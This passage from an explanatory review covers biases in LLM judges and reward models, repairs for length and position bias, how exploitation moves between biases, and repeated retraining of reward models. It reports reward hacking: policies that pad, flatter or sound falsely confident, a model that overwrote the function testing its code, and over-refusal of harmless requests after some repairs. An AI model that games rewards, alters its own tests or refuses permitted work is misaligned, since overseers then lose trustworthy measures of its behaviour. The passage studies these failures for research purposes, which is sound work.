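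Warnings did work better against fake authority. In this test, wrong answers cited invented studies, and Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 errors in 500 comparisons with the standard prompt. A warning corrected 62 of these errors, while self-critique corrected only 28. In its critiques, the model often labelled a citation as fabricated but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased. A warning makes the model discount the citation before it gives a verdict, whereas self-critique comes after the verdict, which the model often upholds.

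Yin and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect bias in a judge's reasoning and prompt the judge to reconsider. It had been trained on four biases. When tested with three judges on three new biases, it made the judge worse in five of nine cases. It also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, even though position bias was one of the four it had been trained on. Gemma 4's consistency fell from 84% to 60%. Training the detection model on the new biases would probably help, but someone would first have to identify each bias and collect examples.

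These tests mostly used questions with known answers, and for the three new biases the researchers always gave the attractive feature to the wrong answer. The tests are therefore little evidence of whether a warned judge becomes unfair to correct answers that are confident or well formatted.

Some biases persist even when the judge is warned about them. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told judges that an answer was a revision and that an earlier version had received a low score, which the researchers had drawn at random. Seven of eight models then marked the answer lower than they did without the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5, which reduced the share of answers it accepted by 22 percentage points. On the one numerical task where the researchers tried remedies, neither step-by-step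 reasoning nor an instruction to disregard the note reduced the effect. Leaving old scores out of the prompt avoids the problem.

Combining methods helps some judges more than others. Soumik had each judge fill in a scoring rubric and reason step by step, once in each order. Agreement with human labels rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained too little to rule out chance.

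For open models, developers can also examine the judge's activations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that biases in LLM judges, like those in reward models, lie along particular directions in the activations. Subtracting the direction for a bias returned scores on biased answers to normal, whereas random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. Developers can also use these directions to flag suspect verdicts. Given one verdict that a bias had lowered and one that it had not, a simple formula based on the activations identified the lowered one 82% of the time on three unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with about 63% for a method that used only the text.

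### Covering biases that nobody has named

Each bias in Xu and colleagues' study had its own direction, so a developer has to know about a bias before subtracting it. Most other repairs also require knowing the bias in advance. Yin and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to look for "any systematic bias" in its verdicts without naming one. Averaged over the seven biases, this produced a little over half the improvement of a critique that named the right bias. For length bias, the gain was only 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 when the critique named it.

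Multicalibration requires a judge's probabilities to be right within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those where the first answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. Ordinary calibration only requires them to be right overall. For example, when the judge gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, people should choose that answer 70% of the time. A biased judge can pass this test if it is overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones.

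*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* applies the idea without a list of groups. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. A program then uses the judge's stated confidence and the difference between the two embeddings to find groups of comparisons where the judge's probabilities depart from human choices, and adjusts the probabilities there.

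The researchers tested the method on five sets of human preferences without telling the program which comparisons involved which bias. The median reduction in calibration error was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for self-preference. None of the existing corrections they compared, including length control, reduced the error for length by a median of more than 22%. The judge's agreement with people also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Explicitly naming the groups reduced the error for length by about another third.

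The mathematics also shows what the method can miss. Let $\lambda$ measure the part of the judge's error that the embeddings fail to capture, $\varphi$ the part of group membership that they fail to capture, and $p$ the group's share of all comparisons. In the worst case, a bias of

$$\frac{\lambda\varphi}{p}$$

remains within the group however well the program does its work. Suppose a judge gives every first answer a 50% chance. In a fifth of comparisons, the first answer has some quality that the embeddings don't register, and people always choose it. In the rest, they choose the first answer 37.5% of the time. Overall, people choose it exactly half the time, so the judge looks perfectly calibrated. Here $\lambda$ is 0.25 and $\varphi$ is 0.4, which gives a bias of 0.5 within the group, and the program has no way to find it. If the embeddings capture either the error or the group completely,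 the product is zero and this source of bias disappears.

The method also needs many human labels. It worked best on the largest collections, with tens of thousands of comparisons, and left errors of around 12–13% on the smallest, which had 709. Rare biases are harder to correct for the same reason.

A more basic problem is that multicalibration treats human choices as the truth. A perfectly multicalibrated judge reproduces any preference for length in the human labels, as does a reward model fitted to them. The method would correct a judge that exaggerates this preference, but it would introduce the preference into an unbiased judge. As with reward models, the correction may also fail on answers unlike those people have labelled.

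## When exploitation moves from one bias to another

Most repairs remove one named bias and leave the rest of the overseer unchanged. A policy trained against the repaired overseer can no longer exploit that bias, but it can still exploit others, and the repair may make one of them easier to exploit. This shift from one bias to another is displacement, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They study it with a mathematical argument, a training experiment and a survey of published repairs.

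### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described the general problem in the mid-2010s and called it "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose a machine picks whichever option scores highest, and its designers dislike that option and add a penalty that rules it out. The machine then picks the next option down, which is likely to be very similar because it scored well for much the same reasons. For example, a machine built to make people happy and penalised for giving them heroin might give them a different drug.

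Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with very capable systems that search widely for ways to raise their score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed how a related failure can arise from plain optimisation. In their model, people value many things that compete for the same resources, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Maximising those eventually takes resources away from all the others, and people can end up worse off than before. As one remedy, they consider letting people keep updating the objective.

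Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's objective leaves out something people value. A length-biased overseer has the opposite fault, because its score includes something people don't value, and a repair removes it. The closest experimental precedent comes from image recognition, where networks often identify an object by an irrelevant cue such as its background. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported that training a network to ignore one such cue made it rely more on another, a problem they compared to whac-a-mole.

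### Three premises

Lamparth and colleagues assume that the irrelevant features of answers are correlated with one another, that each carries some information about quality, and that training keeps pushing the score up after a repair.

Penalizing length is likely to shift exploitation from a bias toward long answers to a bias toward confident ones. Models' answers tend to be longer when they are uncertain because they contain more hedges, so a length penalty is partly a penalty on hedging. Reward models also often give hedged answers lower scores, so the policy has no incentive to keep the hedges.

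The relation between length and sycophancy is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged all of these people to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after adjusting for differences between models and posts, so rewarding shorter answers could also reward flattery. But a second measure of sycophancy, a yes-or-no verdict that each model gave separately, had no reliable relation to length. Lamparth and colleagues also cite work by Mohammad Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit only padding or only sycophancy became worse on both. If that is the usual pattern, fixing one of these biases would help with the other.

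An overseer tends to have many biases at once because these features carry some information about quality. A reward model fitted to human preferences learns to use any feature that helps predict those preferences.

Training can also exploit many other biases. Zifan Wang and colleagues audited Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the previous section, by rewriting answers without changing their length. Ten of the 17 features they tested raised the reward model's score but led a strong LLM judge to rate the answer worse, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The auditors caution that a policy does not necessarily learn every bias its reward model has.

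### A worked example

Suppose a reference model's answers vary in quality, length and confidence. We standardize each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.4, and quality is unrelated to either. The reward model's score is quality plus length plus half of confidence, and the KL weight $\beta$ is 1.

If the features follow a normal distribution, the ideal policy keeps the same spread of answers as the reference model and shifts the averages by $\Sigma w/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances and $w$ lists the weights in the score:

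$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&-0.4\\0&-0.4&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\\0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Quality rises by 1, length by 0.8 and confidence by only 0.1. Confidence has a weight of 0.5, which would raise it by 0.5 on its own, but the reward for length lowers it by 0.4 because long answers tend to hedge.

A developer now removes the length term, so the weights become 1, 0 and 0.5.

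| Average shift from the reference model | Before the repair | After, same KL weight | After, same KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.24 |
| Confidence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Score gained from length and confidence | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

With the KL weight unchanged, confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.5, although the reward model's bonus for confidence is the same as before. It rises because the repair removed the length bonus, which had been holding confidence down. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, confidence would be 0.5 both before and after the repair. With a correlation of +0.4, it would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, so the repair would reduce both biases.

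Confidence can also rise if the developer trains harder after the repair. Changing the policy gains less reward under the repaired score, so the policy stays closer to the reference model. Its KL distance, which in this model is $w^\top \Sigma w/2\beta^2$, falls from 0.925 to 0.625. A developer might respond by training harder, until the policy has moved as far as the old one did. Every shift then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{0.925/0.625}$, or about 1.22, which takes confidence to 0.61 and quality to 1.22. Even without any correlation, confidence would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 and quality from 1 to 1.34. The idea that pressure moves from one bias to another fits this second mechanism better than the first.

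The repair shifted only part of the exploitation from length to confidence. Before the repair, the policy gained 0.80 points from length and 0.05 from confidence. It now gains nothing from length and 0.25–0.30 from confidence, so exploitation of confidence has grown to five or six times its earlier level, while total exploitation has fallen by about two thirds. The remaining share of the length bias is zero, but about a third of the original exploitation continues through confidence, which a half-life calculated for length alone would not count.

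### Sorting the outcomes

In the example, quality was unrelated to length, so the repair did not change quality when the KL weight stayed the same. In general, let $\rho$ be the correlation of length with confidence and $\sigma$ its correlation with quality in the reference model's answers. Removing a length weight of $a$ changes average confidence by $-\rho a/\beta$ and average quality by $-\sigma a/\beta$. If longer answers tend to be better, with $\sigma$ at 0.3, the repair lowers quality by 0.3 units, because the bonus for length had happened to favor better answers. The repair raises quality if longer answers tend to be worse.

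Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by these two changes, comparing a policy trained on the repaired scores with one trained on the original scores.

| True reward | No other irrelevant feature moves | Another irrelevant feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

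The worked example is a neutral substitution if the KL weight stays the same and a contaminated success if the KL distance does.

The label "substitution" is broader than displacement, because it covers any change in another irrelevant feature, including an improvement. In several of the paper's numerical examples, the second bias shrinks. A repair for length bias that also made a policy less sycophantic could never count as a clean success under this scheme, which seems too strict.

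To distinguish between two possible causes of overcorrection, a developer can train one policy with a quarter of the correction, another with half, and a third with three quarters. If any of them gives better answers than a policy trained with no correction, the full correction was too large. If none does, the feature carried information that the overseer needed, and changing the size of the correction won't help.

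The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the correction. In one of their simulations, extra length raises the score of a typical answer but lowers the score of a very short one. A correction estimated from typical answers therefore subtracts a bonus for length, while one estimated from very short answers adds a bonus. With the same reward model and reference model, the first correction lowered the policy's true reward by 0.10 and the second raised it by 0.14.

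### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle it

Developers often check a repair on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers that other models have written. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic from such a set can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

Their proof uses the same elements as the worked example. A reward model gives equal weight to quality, length and confidence, and a repair removes length. The three features are uncorrelated on the benchmark. Four developers then use the repaired reward model to train four different reference models. The table shows the results for $\beta = 1$.

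| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four developers have the same benchmark, the same reward model and the same repair, so every number they can compute from the benchmark is identical. Two of them end up with better policies and two with worse ones. The result depends on what each reference model tends to write, and the benchmark has no information about that. (Confidence falls in both of the middle rows. Reversing its correlation with length would make it rise instead, and the proof would work just as well.)

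Tests that only count correct rankings also fail to detect changes in the scale of a reward model's scores. Halving all the scores leaves every ranking unchanged but affects the policy in the same way as doubling the KL penalty. Repairs usually change the spread of scores, so part of their effect on the policy may come from that change alone.

The proof does not rule out benchmarks being useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models of varying quality and then optimised policies against them. Benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the results when the reward models picked the best of several answers, and at 0.61 after reinforcement learning. These correlations are high enough to help screen out bad reward models, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any particular one.

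An exception arises when the benchmark consists of the reference model's own answers. A developer who knows $\beta$ can then estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely writes, and those are the cases most likely to surprise the developer.

A developer can tell the outcomes apart by testing the trained policies' own answers. The developer trains one policy on the old scores and another on the repaired ones, samples answers from both, and compares the two policies' averages for each irrelevant feature and for true reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is sufficient, and the proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. But nobody can measure true reward directly, so in practice the developer needs a stand-in that doesn't share the overseer's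 biases.

They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a second reference model. A developer who can't afford full training can have each version of the reward model pick the best of many answers instead.

### A length penalty in a real training run

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The policy wrote four answers to each request. The length penalty, $\lambda$, was 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens. They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps.

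Afterwards they gave every policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and asked for an answer and the probability that the answer was right. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and a sycophancy test in which a user challenges the model's answer.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
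| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The stronger penalty cut answers from 204 tokens to 170. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Sycophancy did not change significantly, even though it was linked to length in the Reddit data. MMLU scores held steady, so a developer who relied on them would not have seen the harm.

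This is better evidence than most because it includes runs without a penalty. In those runs, ordinary training on the same requests left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the change. At $\lambda = 4$, the differences in confidence and accuracy were too small to rule out chance.

The experiment is clearer evidence of harm than of exploitation moving to another bias. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. The researchers didn't check whether the reward model rewarded these policies for their extra confidence, as it would if they were exploiting a confidence bias. They expect that it did, because other studies have found that reward models favour confident wording. They also didn't count refusals, which a grader looking for the right answer would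 presumably mark wrong.

The strength of the penalty also matters. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and the milder penalty brought them back to roughly their original length. The clear damage came from a penalty twice as strong, which made answers much shorter than they were before training. A developer who only wanted to cancel the growth in length would have stopped at the milder penalty. The size of the damage is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

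The nearest thing to a replication is an earlier study by Yuchun Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues describe. It applied the same kind of length penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a different reward model. The penalised policy still got worse late in training, but its remaining fault was almost the opposite of overconfidence. It was too cautious and refused requests it should have answered. This suggests that which bias exploitation moves to depends on the models involved, although Miao and colleagues illustrated the refusals with examples and didn't measure them against an unpenalised policy.

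### Published length corrections on a second test

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct a reward model's scores without retraining the model. They treat each score as the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve of score against length to many answers, giving the most weight to answers of similar length, and then subtract it. Suppose that answers of 500 characters average 1 point and answers of 2,000 characters average 3. When two such answers are compared, the method takes 2 points off the longer one. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

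The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length on average. In the original tests, it still raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models, with individual changes ranging from −1.0 to 9.2. When Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose training examples for policies, the length-controlled win rate improved in all four combinations of policy and reward model they tried.

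Lamparth and colleagues retested this correction, as described earlier, and found that it worked across all answers but often failed among answers to the same request. They had five reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each request. After the correction, the models mostly favoured shorter answers to AlpacaEval's general requests and longer answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The first two columns of results give the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same request.

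| Reward model | Length correlation, general requests | Length correlation, mathematics | Win rate against uncorrected choices | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.02 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | −0.01 → 0.13 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
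| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The likely reason is that requests differ from one another. Hard mathematics problems draw long answers that often fail, so across all problems longer answers get lower scores. The correction treats this as a bias against length and adds points to longer answers. But the reward model is only used to compare answers to the same problem, where no such bias existed, so the added points create a bias toward longer answers. Training also compares answers to the same request.

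The correction did modest damage. On general requests, the corrected choices were significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two others, and every win rate was within two points of even. The one large loss was in mathematics, where AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped 3.6 points. Like the method's inventors, the researchers used its standard settings without tuning them to each reward model. They didn't measure confidence or any other feature of the chosen answers, so these losses could come from overcorrection or displacement.

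They also retested Fein and colleagues' method, which projects a length direction out of the activations. On general requests, it beat the uncorrected choices for four of the five reward models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, its win rate was 46.2%, lower than any win rate from the score correction. Some of the same researchers worked on both the projection method and the retest, so an independent test would be useful.

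### Thirty published repairs

None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to show a clean success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes only from the retest above. Another 12 found that the trained policy improved but didn't check a full list of other biases. The other 13 didn't measure the policy's improvement. None of the 30 measured a trained policy's confidence, even though confidence is one of the most likely targets when exploitation moves away from length.

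The finding is that evidence is missing, and most of these repairs may well have worked. But a few details look like warnings. One method, CROME, improved answers to ordinary requests but also increased refusals of harmless ones by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points at every setting, compared with the unrepaired reward model. Another early repair balanced the training labels so that longer answers stopped winning more often. On one dataset, this lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance.

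Even a reported improvement may not carry over to other models. ODIN, a 2024 method, gives a reward model one output for length and another for quality, then discards the length output. In the original experiments, it produced better policies at the same answer length. Two later groups rebuilt it and found no advantage, though one group's training run may have failed.

Newer repairs target more faults at once. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removes several directions together from a reward model's final weights, each representing a fault such as citing fake authority or dropping a necessary caveat. On a fixed set of answer pairs, accuracy on the targeted faults rose for all eight reward models, by 21 percentage points on average. But the repair did not target polished writing that hides a mistake, and on pairs with that fault, accuracy fell for four of the eight models, by up to 4.7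 points. Fixed pairs can therefore catch some side effects of a repair, if the test includes pairs with the affected fault.

### Does displacement matter if the answers improve?

A developer could reasonably accept a repair that raises true reward but makes a lesser bias worse. In the worked example with equal KL distance, quality rises by 22% and total exploitation falls by almost two thirds, so it would be a mistake to refuse the repair because confidence went up. The BiasReducer experiment described earlier gives similar evidence, since editing several features at once made two trained policies less sycophantic without lowering their rated quality.

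There are still two reasons to measure the displaced bias. First, the new model may harm some users more than the old one did, even if the average user prefers it. Someone who asks for medical facts, for example, may be harmed more by a confident mistake than by three paragraphs of padding. Second, the new model's answers are labeled in the next round, so a bias that nobody noticed in this round can be stronger at the start of the next.

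The classification uses averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones. It also covers only the features on the developer's list, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that even a thorough test can establish only that exploitation has not moved to another measured feature. For example, the audit of Skywork-Llama-8B found that this reward model gives extra points for invented quotations from officials. A developer who tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy would not notice if a policy started inventing them.

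## What repeated retraining of the reward model achieves

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels doesn't require the developer to know about a bias first, as targeted repairs do. If the policy has learned to exploit some feature, its new answers will show that feature often. If raters mark those answers down, the next reward model will learn to do the same.

In each round of iterated RLHF, raters compare pairs of the current policy's answers. The developer trains a new reward model on these comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds, and then trains a policy using its scores. In the next round, raters compare answers from that policy.

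Researchers retrained reward models repeatedly before they used the method on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They collected comparisons, updated the reward model and trained the programs at the same time. When they collected comparisons only at the start, a program learning the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys.

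### How true reward falls under a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens without new labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters, and its scores counted as true reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised policies against them. True reward rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, it followed

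$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so true reward peaked later and higher.

Suppose a developer covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, the result is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k)$$

At the distance where true reward would peak with one round, $k$ rounds give $1 + \ln k$ times as much of it, or about 1.7 times for two rounds, 2.1 for three and 2.4 for four. Each extra round adds less than the one before, but the formula sets no upper limit on the total. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds became short enough, and they didn't test its assumptions. Retraining also leaves $a$ unchanged, so it doesn't help with errors such as random noise that makes some answers look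 better than they are.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues ran the cycle for four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. Each round added labels on 1,000 requests. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one with four. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it did very little to restrain the policy.

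They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | Newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all labels | Keeping all labels worked best, and the sample did slightly better than the newest labels |
| Reward to train against | Newest reward model; average or minimum of all the models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; with 160 million parameters, the average and the minimum came close to the result from keeping all labels |
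| Starting point for the policy | The original model; a blend of last round's starting and final policies; last round's final policy | The original model was the most reliable start, and last round's policy was the worst |

Exploitation shrank with each round when the researchers kept all labels and restarted from the original model. In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, true reward stayed positive at that divergence, whichever labels they kept. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth in every setting. If each round of human labelling took six weeks, as the small contracts described earlier did, three rounds would take a little over four months.

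Keeping all labels may have helped more by adding data than by preserving old labels. By the fourth round, this method gave the reward model four times as much data as the others. The fixed-size sample also included old labels but no extra data, and it barely beat the newest labels alone. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and a single round here supplied only 1,000.

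Policies that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs from the blended starting point improved on average, but the worst ones still didn't recover.

Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. If 99.9% of its answers contain a given exploit, a better reward model will rarely have an answer without it to reward. The KL penalty can also hinder recovery, because in the blended runs it measured distance from the new starting point and so discouraged the policy from moving away from its learned behavior.

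Restarting has a drawback too, since it discards any real improvement from the previous round's policy training, which the policy then has to relearn from the improved reward model.

These are small models. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by about the same amount. This is weak evidence that the pattern would hold for larger policies, because it comes from only two sizes.

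### Does the cycle converge?

Repeated retraining would have nothing left to correct if it reached a reward model that further retraining didn't change. Theorists call such a model performatively stable.

Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem by Juan Perdomo and colleagues that guarantees retraining converges steadily to a stable model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Suppose a one-unit change in the reward model alters the answers enough to shift the next reward model by half a unit. The distance from the stable model then halves each round. If the shift is one and a half units instead, the distance can grow.

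Policy training generally breaks this condition. For the ideal policy, a change of 0.1 in the score gap between two answers multiplies their relative odds by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, or about 2.7 when the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.1. At a weight of 0.01, the same change multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy. The cycle may still converge when the theorem doesn't apply, but convergence isn't guaranteed.

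A stable reward model could also be wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that a policy and its overseer can settle into a new form of exploitation that is harder to see. Repeated retraining can remove exploitation only if raters label the policy's new answers before it moves far beyond them, each new reward model retains what was learned from earlier labels, and the labels are correct.

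### How fast new exploits appear

Policies can learn an exploit much faster than people can label it. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to overwrite the function testing its code within about 80–100 steps in every unprotected run. This took roughly an hour and a half, since a full 200-step run took about three hours. *Cooper* (2025) reports that a policy's accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its score from a fixed reward model jumped almost to the maximum. Updating the reward model alongside the policy prevented the drop in accuracy.

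Researchers have therefore started to update overseers during training, with language models doing most of the raters' work. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) recorded when each new exploit was found. They trained one 35-billion-parameter policy to reply as a counsellor and another to write short stories, for 200 steps each. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and could add one penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to reward. A judge then checked every answer and subtracted half a point for each penalised habit it found.

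The language model added 20 penalties in counselling, or one every ten steps on average, and 15 in story writing. In story writing, 11 of the 15 came in the first 100 steps, so new exploits may have been running out. The drop was much smaller in counselling, from 11 penalties in the first 100 steps to nine in the second.

These dates record when the language model detected a habit, which may be well after it began. Many of the penalties overlap. Five of the 20 in counselling concern explanations of symptoms or exercises that the client hadn't asked for, and they date from steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. The policy may have kept lecturing in ways that the existing penalties didn't cover, or the language model kept describing the same fault in new words.

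The penalties probably didn't cause most of these habits, because the habits also spread in a policy trained without penalties. By the end of training, over 90% of that policy's counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two, but the most common habits continued at a low rate until training ended, so this repair was also incomplete.

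The penalised policy gave better answers. On a counselling benchmark scored from 1 to 6, it peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80, while the policy without penalties peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. Two other judges confirmed that the penalised policy finished well ahead.

Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 or so pairs plus about 15,000 that marked the penalised habits as worse. They trained a new policy on the new scores. The policy's quality rose and then fell again while its score kept climbing. Its exploits were mostly different from the old ones, as one would expect if exploitation had moved to other biases.

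This was only one round of retraining, and the new labels had a weakness because the preferred answer in each new pair had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. If that model had an unnoticed bias, answers that exploited it could be labeled as preferred. New judgments from psychologists, whose annotations were the basis for the original training data, might have worked better. Retraining barely changed the model's accuracy on a standard test, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so the test did not show how its weaknesses had changed.

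Even continual updates to the reward model can fail. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a reward model that read the generator's internal representation of a video. With a fixed reward model and nothing tying the generator to real footage, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Refitting the reward model on the generator's latest output delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A score for the amount of movement in the videos dropped from 84 at step 350 to 17 at step 450. At a lower learning rate, the score took longer to fall but had reached 19 by step 750.

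The version that worked also kept the generator's output close to real videos and stopped rewarding the generator for scoring higher than those videos. Its movement score was 87 at step 600. The slower of the failed runs was last measured at step 750, so this comparison doesn't rule out a later decline in the version that worked.

All these methods respond to exploits after they appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that scoring criteria updated during training adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced. More frequent updates shorten the time an exploit goes unpunished but don't reduce it to zero.

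### Keeping what earlier rounds taught

A reward model can lose an earlier correction if the developer trains it only on new answers. Once a policy stops padding its answers, raters see few padded answers to mark down, so the next reward model may reward padding again.

Something similar happened in the story-writing experiment, where the language model added a penalty for excessive length at step 25. The system dropped any penalty that no answer in the latest batch triggered, and by step 45 the language model had to add the length penalty again.

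In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory helps a language model revise rubrics, the written criteria a judge uses to score answers. In one version, the model revised the rubric at each step using only the latest answers. In another, it could also consult records of earlier failures and revisions.

| Rubric during training | Science questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
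| Fixed from the start | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| Revised with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 |
| Final rubric from the run with memory, used unchanged from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 |

Revision without memory was only 0.2 points better than no revision, a difference that could easily be chance. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a new policy trained on the finished rubric, with no further changes to it, got almost all of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore came from the accumulated criteria, not from changing them during training. A developer may be able to reuse the rubric from one run, at least for a similar model, instead of repeating the whole cycle.

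Old criteria stored in memory may not be worth reusing. *HarnessRL* (2026) logs one chemistry task in which the system restored two criteria at step 260, then reduced their weight at step 280 after flagging a criterion as spurious.

### When the raters share the bias

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the labels could not be wrong, because the 7-billion-parameter model that supplied them also defined true reward. If that model scored padded answers higher, padding counted as quality. Gao and colleagues used the same design and acknowledged that it leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. They cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

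The total error of a reward model has two parts:

$$r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{true}} = (r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{rater}}) + (r_{\text{rater}} - r_{\text{true}})$$

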